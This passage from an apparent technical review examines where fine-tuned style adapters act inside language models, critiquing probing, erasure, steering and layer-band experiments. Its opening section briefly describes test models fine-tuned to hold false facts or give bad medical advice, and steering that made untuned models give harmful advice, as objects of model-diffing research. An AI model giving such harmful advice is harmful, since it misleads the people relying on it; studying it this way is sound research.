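The columns of the two W matrices are the features' directions, and z_Δ holds the strengths of the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary. Shared features can't contribute to this term. The team also had each model answer general prompts and ran both sets of answers through both models to bring out differences that ordinary text might not show. Training used about 200 million tokens for up to 20,000 features, or at least 10,000 tokens per feature, while Blackwell and Holman had fewer than one training vector per feature.

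The method found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour in all ten test models, which had learned things like false facts about baking or bad medical advice. Reserving shared features worked for six models, and plain BatchTopK for four or five. Kassem and colleagues also checked for false discoveries by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, and every non-shared feature had an R between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have no difference to explain. Comparing two adapters trained on the same text from different seeds would be a harder test, and closer to the problem a study of style faces.

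They also added the directions they had found to the untuned models. The untuned model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the direction was added. Steering along the main bad-advice direction made untuned models give harmful advice. The later layers could evidently act on these directions before fine-tuning, which supports the view that tuning uses existing features. However, the direction from a model trained to prefer cats made the untuned model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Fine-tuning may have added the particular preference to an existing, broader feature. It could learn an author's style in the same way, by adding details specific to one writer to an existing feature for formal prose.

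Even a good crosscoder can't by itself distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places, a limitation Minder and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. For a style adapter, it would help to give the base model several pages by the imitated author, then a neutral passage, and use Latent Scaling on the passage to check whether the supposedly new feature appears in the base model's states. If it does, fine-tuning has made permanent something the base model could already do after reading enough of the author. If the feature stays absent however many pages the model reads, the case that training created it is much stronger.

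## Where in the network the style is: localised or distributed

If a few layers of the fine-tuned model carry the author's style, a researcher can concentrate on those, and could perhaps remove the style by switching off one part of the adapter. Published work has placed style in the late layers, in the middle layers and throughout the network, partly because the researchers measured different things.

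### Four meanings of "where"

A layer can be the place where the style "is" in any of these senses:

- A probe identifies the author most accurately from that layer's hidden states.
- Fine-tuning changed that layer's weights the most.
- The tuned model's hidden states differ most from the base model's at that layer.
- An intervention at that layer changes the style of what the model writes.

Different ways of locating the style can pick out different layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has four layers and an adapter corrects only layers 1 and 3. The layer 1 correction adds 1 to one coordinate of every hidden state. The layer 3 correction is five times as large, but it applies only to the names of the author's characters, which occur in the training text and not in the test prompts. Layer 2's attention block gathers evidence about the author from earlier words, so a probe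 works best just after it. Layer 4 doubles the coordinate that layer 1 altered. The output matrix then adds that coordinate to the semicolon's score, which raises the probability of a semicolon from 5% in the base model to 28%.

| Layer | Probe's AUC | Size of weight change | Activation difference | Semicolon probability with this layer's correction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
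| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 2 | 28% |

The probe does best at layer 2, the weights changed most at layer 3, the activations differ most at layer 4, and only layer 1 affects the writing.

Even the last column depends on the kind of intervention. Switching off the correction in layer 1 shows where the change enters. If the experimenter instead copies the tuned model's hidden state into the base model, the extra semicolons appear no matter which layer the state is copied from, because the residual stream carries the change to later layers.

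A style is localised if a small set of components is enough to produce it, or if the model can't produce it without them. Let s(A) be the style score when the adapter's corrections are on only in the set of components A. The share of the style gain that A keeps is

share(A) = [s(A) − s(none)] / [s(all) − s(none)].

A is sufficient if switching on A alone keeps nearly all of the fine-tuning gain, and necessary if switching on everything except A keeps almost none of it. Suppose the base model scores 10 and the full adapter scores 60. With only layers 9–16 switched on, the score is 50, so those layers keep 80% of the gain and are nearly sufficient. With only those layers switched off, the score is 45, so the other layers keep 70% of the gain and layers 9–16 are far from necessary.

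Whether the style is localised or distributed also depends on what counts as a component. A change can involve only a few directions and still occur in every layer. For example, Gröger and colleagues trained one constant vector for each layer.

### Neurons that respond to Melville

The narrowest location anyone has proposed for style is a set of individual neurons. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for them in a GPT-2 Medium that had not been fine-tuned. This is an old, small model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. Enkhbayar ran Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and a GPT-4 imitation of the same length through the model, and averaged each neuron's activation over 512-token chunks. Of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16–23, 27,122 activated differently on the two texts at p < 0.05.

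That is 83% of the neurons, when chance alone would give 5%, so the difference is hardly localised. As with StyleVector's probe, the neurons may also be responding to machine-written text rather than to the author's style.

The number of chunks is probably inflated as well. Enkhbayar reports 156 chunks of Melville with an overlap of 128 tokens, but 14,000 words would make only about 50 such chunks. The reported number fits chunks that start every 128 tokens. Neighbouring chunks would then share three quarters of their text, but the significance test treats them as independent.

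Enkhbayar concludes that style processing occurs mainly in late layers, but counted neurons only in those layers. The paper describes layers 0–15 as showing minimal discrimination but gives no figures for them. Its figures for the later layers conflict. The largest effect size is 1.4 (layer 18) in the text but 3.12 (layer 21) in the tables. The text also puts the average effect at about 0.1, but the average must be at least 0.18 if 83% of neurons passed the test, because with this many chunks a neuron needs an effect of about 0.22 to pass.

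Enkhbayar then removed the most discriminating neurons in layer 21 while the model wrote.

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | No change |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better |

Removing 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar infers that neurons that respond to literary text can interfere with writing it. However, the score combines only short words, sentence length and comma density, so prose could score well without sounding like Melville. Other removals had no consistent effect. Removing ten neurons one at a time improved the score by 8.8% on average, but four of the removals made it worse, one by 32.6%. Removing neurons from one, two, three and four layers made it worse by 3.4%, 11.4%, 1.8% and 20.7%, respectively. These uneven results may be mostly sampling noise, and the paper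 has no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

Strengthening such neurons also moved the text in the direction that raises the score. When Enkhbayar multiplied the 20 most Melville-leaning neurons in each layer by 2.5, the share of short words rose from 38% to 46% and comma density from 3.8 to 5.2. If strengthening these neurons and removing them can both raise the score, the score is weak evidence of what they do.

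Memorisation may also have affected the results. The prompts came from *Bartleby* itself, and in the published sample the unaltered model continues the story's opening almost word for word. Removing neurons could therefore have disrupted the model's recall of the story without affecting its ability to imitate the style.

### Fifty adapters for fifty people

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, studied adapters trained on individuals, which are closer to a tuned model. Deng invented 50 people with a language model's help and trained a rank-128 adapter for each person on about a dozen questions and answers about them. The adapters changed the query, key, value and output matrices in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. Deng measured the size of the change to each of these 144 matrices as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then averaged it over the 50 people.

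Nine of the ten largest corrections were to query matrices in layers 21–35. The largest, in layer 35, was 1.65 times the average of all 144 corrections. The sizes of the largest corrections varied by only about 8% to 12% from person to person, so the pattern was much the same for everyone.

But a larger matrix has more entries to add up. Qwen3-4B's query matrices have four times as many entries as its key and value matrices, so if every entry changed by the same amount, the query corrections would measure twice as large. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries removes this effect:

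| Matrix | Shape | Average size of correction | Typical change per entry, in ten-thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 2,560 | 0.668 | 2.06 |
| Output | 2,560 × 4,096 | 0.558 | 1.72 |
| Value | 1,024 × 2,560 | 0.354 | 2.19 |
| Key | 1,024 × 2,560 | 0.331 | 2.04 |

The value matrices changed slightly more per entry than the query matrices. Deng found the same two-to-one ratio of query to key corrections in Llama-3.1-8B and took it as a sign that the two models share a mechanism. Llama's query matrices are also four times the size of its key matrices, which would produce that ratio even without a shared mechanism.

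Differences in matrix size don't affect the concentration by depth, because all the query matrices are the same size. The concentration is modest, though. The query correction in layer 35 is 18% larger than the average query correction, and the smallest of the nine query corrections in the top ten is 6% larger than that average.

Deng's removal experiment gives stronger evidence. Deng switched off one set of corrections at a time and asked the models about things the person had mentioned and things the person had not. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

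| Corrections switched off | Things never mentioned | Things mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Query, layers 21–35 | +33.0 | −19.7 |
| Query, layers 5–19 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Value, layers 21–35 | +18.7 | −12.0 |

Switching off the same number of query corrections in lower layers made almost no difference, so the upper layers matter for how these adapters answer questions about facts. A single shift towards answering "no, we have not discussed that" could explain both changes, because it would make the model right more often about things never mentioned and wrong more often about things that were.

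In the abstract, Deng attributes both the adapters' advantage in style and their failure to abstain to the same query matrices, but this experiment didn't measure style. The style results come from other adapters, of rank 64, which Deng trained on short stories by 50 real authors. Deng measured how much these adapters raised the log-probability of the last 100 characters of unseen stories, and compared them with the base model alone and with the base model given retrieved passages from the author's earlier stories.

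| Base model | Gain over no history, nats per token | Gain over retrieval, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.473 | 0.413 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.041 | 0.003 |

A gain of 0.473 nats means the tuned Qwen gave the author's real next token about 1.6 times the probability that the base model did, on a geometric average. For Llama the ratio was about 1.04, so there was hardly any gain to locate. Some of Qwen's gain may come from subject matter rather than style.

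Deng did not map the weights of the story adapters or switch off any of their layers. No adapter in the study modified the MLP blocks, so the results can't show whether training would have put the style there if it could.

### Author adapters mixed layer by layer

Other evidence suggests that style is represented in the middle of the network or across most of its depth, consistent with the earlier results from StyleVector, Kulumba and colleagues' encoders and the *Meditations* model.

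Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, let training decide how strongly to apply an adapter at each depth. They first trained an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten authors with plenty of text, teaching it to turn neutral paraphrases back into the author's words. To imitate a new author from 16 short texts, they froze these adapters, picked a few authors with similar styles, and learned only a weight M_ij for adapter i in layer j. The correction to a matrix in layer j is then

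ΔW = Σ_i M_ij B_i A_i.

Four adapters and 32 layers need only 128 weights. A weight can be negative, in which case the model subtracts that adapter's correction. Reinforcement learning set the weights by trying out rewrites and rewarding each one with

reward = √(style × meaning),

where style is how far the rewrite moved toward the new author in an embedding space, and meaning is how well the original and the rewrite imply each other.

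Averaged over ten new authors, the weights were most positive in layers 14–21, small and mixed in sign in layers 0–10, and mostly negative in layers 24–31. Thillainathan and colleagues conclude that most of the information important for style is centred on the middle layers. But the negative weights mean that training also used the late layers, by subtracting corrections there. The weights also varied widely between authors, so the average may not describe any single author well.

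Depth seems to matter. Separate weights for each layer scored 0.34 on the combined measure, and a single weight per adapter scored 0.29. On measures not used in training, the scores were 0.50 and 0.45. But some of the advantage could come from having more weights to adjust.

The pattern of weights still does not show where in the network the style is. The reward includes meaning, so the late layers' negative weights might mainly keep the rewrites close to the original. The corrections that the weights multiply may also differ in size between layers, so a smaller weight can have a larger effect. For example, 0.5 times a correction of size 4 is more than 1 times a correction of size 1. The style score is also doubtful, because it showed almost no correlation (0.10) with human raters' judgements of style, although the raters also agreed poorly with one another.

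When Thillainathan and colleagues barred negative weights, the combined score fell to 0.01. They infer that suppressing adapters in some layers is essential, but a failure of training seems more likely. Giving the single best-matching adapter a weight of 1 in every layer and the others 0 is the same as using that adapter alone, which scored about 0.17. Training therefore missed much better settings that use no negative weights.

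### What different people's adapters have in common

A map of weight changes can also look the same for everyone because much of each adapter isn't specific to its user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, measured this with adapters for about 350 users across four tasks: tagging films, categorising news, writing titles for papers and paraphrasing tweets. Each adapter adjusted the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of a model, 64 matrices in total, each with 4,096 output dimensions.

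For each matrix, they took the corrections of one group of users and found the 32 output directions that captured the most of them. They then calculated how much of a new user's correction ΔW lay along those directions. With the directions as the columns of Q,

coverage = ‖QᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

Random directions would cover 32/4,096 of it, or 0.78%. As a stricter control, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among users and trained adapters on the mixtures.

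| Task | Random directions | Directions from shuffled users | Directions from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 0.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| News categories | 0.8% | 41.1% | 62.1% |
| Paper titles | 0.8% | 53.6% | 67.9% |
| Tweets | 0.8% | 46.2% | 62.0% |

Different users' adapters overlap far more than random directions do. Most of this overlap remains when the adapters are trained on shuffled data, so that part must reflect the task, the base model or the training procedure. Only 14 to 21 percentage points of the overlap depend on keeping each person's examples together. Those points probably come from differences between users, since shuffling averages them away.

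Deng's 50 similar maps may have the same explanation. To show that a location relates to a particular author, a researcher would need to compare the adapter with others trained the same way on shuffled text by many authors.

Sui and colleagues also provide some evidence that person-specific effects occur at every depth. For the film and news tasks, they calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change a user's loss on each question, and ranked the directions accordingly. The rankings correlated more strongly between two questions from the same user than between questions from different users, averaging 0.145 versus 0.008 for films and 0.400 versus 0.059 for news. The same-user correlation was higher at all 64 matrices on both tasks. However, this consistency may reflect a user's preference for certain labels, because both tasks involve writing only a label.

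Much of each correction these adapters make is concentrated in 32 of a matrix's 4,096 directions, but the person-specific effects extend across all the layers.

### Tracing an adapter's effect to the output

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, followed the effects of adapters through the network by path patching, a variant of activation patching. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, using four sets of instructions and answers: Chinese, English, code and dialogue. They then disabled one component c at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the model's preferred next token t*:

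S_c(x) = |p(t* | x) − p_without c(t* | x)|.

MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%, even though the adapters did not modify any MLP blocks. Zuo and colleagues explain that the altered attention output enters the residual stream, where later frozen MLP blocks transform it.

Disabling a whole block also removes everything the base model was doing there, and the MLP share was 56% to 60% even with no adapter. A second experiment isolated the adapter's effect better by leaving the adapter on and replacing one block's output with what that block produced when the adapter was off. The MLP share was then 62% to 64%, about four to six points higher than without an adapter. Searching for style only in the matrices that training changed would therefore miss much of how the change reaches the output.

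Of the three types of corrected matrix, the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the effect through attention and the query and key matrices for about 27% each, though a value matrix in this model has only a seventh as many entries as a query matrix. Ranking the matrices by effect therefore gives a different order from Deng's ranking, which used the size of the correction.

Zuo and colleagues also listed the seven most important layers for each set of instructions. Only layers 0, 1 and 2 were on all four lists. On average, two lists shared 39.5% of their combined layers, compared with about 18% for random lists. They call this layer sparsity, meaning that each task relies on a few layers. The result is evidence against both an even spread and a single location that serves every task. The first three layers may rank highly for reasons that have little to do with adaptation, since disabling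 an early block disturbs everything above it. The ranking also resembled that of the base model before any training, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.89.

The instruction data did not contain any particular author's style. Zuo and colleagues suggest that creative writing may depend on different layers, because it draws more on the later ones.

### The layer-band test

A researcher can locate a style adapter's effect by restricting adapters to bands of layers, or removing them from bands, and scoring the writing. Some similar experiments have used other kinds of text. Zuo and colleagues trained adapters in only eight of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers, chosen by disabling blocks in the base model. The adapted model averaged 59.1% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 56.9% with adapters in every layer. Wang, Engels and colleagues likewise found that one well-chosen layer was enough for three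 of their four tasks.

Predicting whole passages seems to need more layers. Zuo and colleagues trained a 36-layer model on the Chinese instructions with adapters in various numbers of layers, and measured perplexity:

| Layers with an adapter | Chosen layers | First layers | Last layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
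| 24 | 7.91 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 8.36 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Adapting the first 12 layers instead of the last 12 lowered the loss by only 0.06 nats per token, while adapting all 36 lowered it by 0.76 nats compared with the best set of 12. The number of adapted layers therefore mattered much more than which end of the network they were in. But the full set had three times as many trainable parameters as the sets of 12, so the benefit could come from capacity rather than depth. The comparison also relies on loss, which isn't a measure of style.

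Deng trained some user adapters to predict how people would rate products, adapting only the query and value matrices of layers 24–31. These performed exactly as well as rank-8 adapters applied to every layer, but both kinds scored 100% on the main test, so it can't show whether either is better. A perfect score is also implausible for predicting opinions of new products, so the answers may have leaked into the test.

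For style, the comparison needs adapters of equal size. In a model with 32 identical layers, an adapter of rank 12 in every layer has as many parameters as one of rank 16 in 24 layers or rank 48 in eight (32 × 12 = 24 × 16 = 8 × 48). The researcher could divide the model into four bands of eight layers and train ten adapters on the same author: one in all layers, four that each cover one band, four that each leave one band out, and one in eight evenly spaced layers. If the evenly spaced adapter does as well as the best single-band adapter, the adapted layers don't need to be contiguous. Repeating the comparison at equal rank would also be wise, since extra rank may be of little use to a band that already has enough.

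| One band alone | Everything except that band | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps nearly all the style gain | Keeps almost none | The style can be learned only in that band |
| Keeps nearly all | Keeps nearly all | Several parts of the network can learn it |
| Keeps a little | Keeps most | The style is spread across the layers |
| Keeps almost none | Keeps almost none | The band is one necessary step among several |

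Training without a band shows whether other layers can compensate for its absence. Switching off a band in a trained adapter, as Deng did, shows what that adapter relies on. The second test is quicker, but it gives the upper layers inputs they never received in training, so the text may get worse in every respect.

One reason to score style and content separately is to distinguish a loss of style from general damage to the model. Suppose that switching off layers 17–24 lowers the style score from 55 to 30. If the text still follows its summary as well as before, those layers probably contribute to style in particular. If the content score also falls sharply, the model may be damaged more generally. The usual controls for topic, names and copying also apply. Copying matters especially because one band of layers might contribute mainly by helping the model recall the author's books.

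Each kind of adapter needs several training runs. When Zuo and colleagues repeated their layer-selection experiment on Qwen3-32B with three random seeds, the gain over full-depth adapters was −0.2, +0.5 and +0.4 percentage points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss. Each kind also needs testing on several authors, because the weights in AuthorMix varied so much from one author to another. Ten kinds of adapter, five seeds and ten authors make 500 runs, or about 1,000 hours on one GPU at the two hours per adapter that Thillainathan and colleagues report.

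Comparing seeds would also show whether the location is stable. If the band that matters most changes from seed to seed while the style score stays the same, the location depends on chance in the training run and has little to do with the author.

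## From a probe result to a claim about what was learned

Training adapters band by band takes hundreds of runs, whereas a probe needs only the two models and a few hundred passages. It is therefore tempting to argue straight from the probe's score to a conclusion about learning. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A probe identifies the author's style more accurately from the tuned model's hidden states than from the base model's.
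2. The gain doesn't come from the probe itself, the topic or the text.
3. The model uses this information when it writes.
4. So the model has learned the author's style at the layer where the probe improved.

The score on its own supports only premise 1, and even that is less simple than it looks.

### A better score without more information

A probe can improve because fine-tuning moved information to the position that the probe reads. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues fine-tuned three small encoders to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They then trained linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had changed places. Each probe read either a special first token, which the grammar classifier also used, or the average of all tokens. The table shows the probes' gains in layers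 7–12, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Probe on the first token | Probe on the average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 |

Before fine-tuning, probes scored higher on the average of the sentence's token vectors than on the first token's vector. Most of the information was probably already in those vectors, and training gathered it into the one the grammar classifier uses.

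A style probe on the last token has the same problem. The model chooses its next word from that position, so gathering information there may be how it learns to write like the author. But this supports a narrower claim, since the base model would already have had the information elsewhere in the passage. Running the last-token and averaged probes on both the base and tuned models would show whether tuning did more than move information. If only the last-token probe improves, tuning has mostly moved information. If the averaged probe improves as well, tuning has probably made something about the author decodable that wasn't before.

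The amount of training text also affects probe results. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) reports that fine-tuning BERT on larger datasets changed more of what probes could decode from it. If the probe gains nine points for a prolific novelist and three for an essayist, the reason may be that the novelist wrote more. Training both adapters on the same number of tokens for the same number of steps removes the difference in data size.

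### A gain that any adapter would produce

Control tasks, text baselines and topic-matched authors deal with most of premise 2, but they don't show that the author's style caused the gain. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property. The property was useless for the task, yet probes could learn to predict it from the models' states. A tuned model might likewise become better at separating authors as a by-product of training on any prose.

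The control is to run the same probe on adapters trained on other text. One could be trained on plain restatements of Melville's books, which keep the content but lose most of the style, and another on an equal amount of Trollope. If the probe for Melville gains nine points with the Melville adapter and eight with the Trollope adapter, nearly all of the gain comes from training on Victorian-era prose.

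Melville shares some habits with Trollope, so subtracting Trollope's gain also subtracts part of Melville's style. It would be better to use several control authors, some close to Melville and some distant, and report the gain for each.

### Erasing what the probe found

A researcher can test premise 3 by removing the information and checking whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a property, then use the same kind of projection as in EDITORS to delete the classifier's directions from the hidden states. They repeat this with new classifiers trained on what remains, until none does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered states. As a control, they erase the same number of random directions.

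They applied this to the states BERT uses to predict words. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of them correctly before any erasure. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Words correct after erasure | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
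| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find where phrases begin and end, but erasing this information did not hurt performance. Erasing coarse part-of-speech categories lowered it by 32 points, whereas erasing 264 random directions lowered it by only four. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because erasing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states at random was almost as damaging.

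Elazar and colleagues also found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. But they compared only six properties, so even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant.

When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, erasing the phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4. BERT seems to use the boundaries a little for this harder task. A test of style should therefore measure the effect on writing rather than on a more convenient task, such as naming the author.

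Even if erasing information doesn't change the writing, the model may still use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of it or another route through the network could preserve the behaviour. This may be why the *Meditations* model kept avoiding contractions without the feature that seemed responsible.

The probe's direction may also be too weak to affect the model's behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. One had a statistically significant probe score of 0.632, but removing it had no effect. Removing another, which scored 0.710, also had no effect. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases can't establish a threshold, but a statistically significant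 probe score is not enough to show that a direction affects behavior.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

An erasure test relies on the probe's direction containing the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions. In their proof, the property has its own coordinates, which are enough to classify every example correctly. But if other features also separate the examples nearest the boundary, a probe trained to maximize the margin will use those features too. On separable data, logistic regression with a very small regularization penalty approaches the same boundary.

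Suppose the first coordinate of a state measures talk of ships and the second measures semicolons. The probe's training passages lie at (1, 1) for Melville and (−1, −1) for Austen. A boundary based on semicolons alone separates them with a margin of 1, while a boundary perpendicular to (1, 1) separates them with a margin of √2. The probe maximizes the margin, so it gives ships and semicolons equal weight. Erasing its direction turns a state (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

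Erasure moves two passages about ships from (1, 0) and (1, 3) to (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1). The semicolon coordinate still separates them, so the style information has survived. The ship coordinate was the same for both and now has opposite signs. If the later layers use only the ship coordinate, the output will change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model was using semicolons.

Kumar and colleagues also consider a probe that relies entirely on the other features. Erasure then damages those features and leaves the property untouched. Repeating the erasure doesn't repair the damage, and enough repetitions can reduce the states to zero. In their experiments, erasure did more harm the more strongly the property was correlated with the model's main task. It even harmed classifiers that hadn't used the property, either by lowering their accuracy or by making them depend on it.

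The proof doesn't rule out every erasure test, because it applies only when the other features separate the examples near the boundary. If Melville and the comparison author both write about ships, ships can't distort the probe in this way. A researcher can also check for damage by training a probe for topic before and after the erasure. Minder and colleagues use a gentler method, putting back the base model's value along the direction, which removes only what tuning changed.

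### What a steering vector can show

The opposite experiment is to add the direction and see whether the style appears. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, relies on this test because probes often find features that have no effect on the output. If the style appears, adding the direction is sufficient to produce it, but this doesn't show that the tuned model uses that direction. Three directions might each make a model write semicolons, and fine-tuning might have used only one of them, or none.

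The size of the push also matters. If tuning moved the states by 0.5 along a direction, and semicolons become common only after a push of 20, the experiment shows how the later layers respond to a shift 40 times larger than the one tuning produced.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this discrepancy. They gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but scrambled the answers. Adding a vector built from correct prompts restored much of the behaviour. However, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

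At those lengths, the vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's states into every remaining layer. At the natural length they had almost no effect, and copying the natural state at a single layer had almost none either. Qwen also responded to several other directions of the same length. Shih and colleagues had picked one task per model on which steering worked well, so these results don't estimate how often the problem occurs.

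In another experiment, they trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then altered the model's internal representation at one of these written tokens without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. This is better evidence because the later computation was evidently using the edited value as the current state. The equivalent for style would be an edit toward Melville that adds semicolons where Melville would have used them, rather than everywhere.

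Failure to steer is also weak evidence, because the best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the means of two classes, and Σ describes how much the states vary within each class. A small λ fully accounts for this variation, which helps a probe, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Steering strength was set so that every direction disturbed neutral text equally.

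Suppose two authors' mean activations differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each author is 4 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second. At λ = 0 the probe's direction is (1/4, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4), so the second coordinate gets 16 times the weight of the first. If the later layers use the first coordinate to produce semicolons, steering along the probe's direction will hardly change how many appear, even though the authors differ on that coordinate and the model uses the difference.

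A concept can also be present in a form that steering can't act on. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, nonlinear probes scored above 0.7 for all five families of facts tested, while steering had no effect.

### A change of readout

Even if the model uses the information, tuning may not have created it. Tuning may only have changed the readout, the way later computation turns what is represented into an output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose internal states distinguish which of two events causes the other, although their yes-or-no answers do not. Laubrock's November 2026 study separates representation from readout most thoroughly, but it examines judging texts rather than writing them.

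Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with the assistants that their developers had made from them by post-training. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. Many models gave the same answer almost every time, so Laubrock scored how strongly they leaned toward "AI" for each text and calculated their sensitivity, d′, from the AUC. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that human texts pushed the model toward "AI" more than AI texts did. A general bias toward one answer can't make d′ negative, because it shifts all texts alike.

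Linear probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers mostly had a d′ near or below zero. Post-trained Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by an average of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. For a model that started at chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only six of the drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29.

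Two developers had published checkpoints that let Laubrock trace the change. Most of it occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. Laubrock then combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching, and also patched states between checkpoints at chosen positions. These are the results for Apertus, a model with 32 layers, on the textbook summaries:

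| Model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest from base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states at the text (layer 16) | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states at the question after the text (layer 16) | 0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states at the text (layer 16) | 0.43 |
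| Base, with fine-tuned states at the question after the text (layer 16) | −0.42 |

The weights responsible were in the early layers, but by the middle of the network their effect was in the states at the question, and exchanging the states at the text made little difference. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text when processing the question. Some hybrids fall well outside the range of the two original models, so the exact values aren't very reliable. The separation was also incomplete in the lower layers of Apertus, where the states at the text carried 22% to 46% of the change into the base model. In the other model, OLMo 2, they carried none.

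Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on all six base models separated true statements from false ones perfectly, with the maximum d′ of 4.54. But the base models' own answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54.

### The training study

To test whether training data can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the OLMo 2 base model. The training data for every adapter included the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some adapters, it also included about 2,000 judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news article, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three seeds.

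| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the judgments of news and textbooks but made those of chats worse than chance. The scores of fresh probes for authorship, however, barely changed. On the chats, they were 1.42 in the base model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after training.

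Laubrock proposes that the adapters learned to read out the signs of AI-written news, which are misleading in chats. To test this, Laubrock fitted a news probe on the base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based only on words or characters predicted the answers less well. So the adapters seem to have taught the model to use something that the base model already represented.

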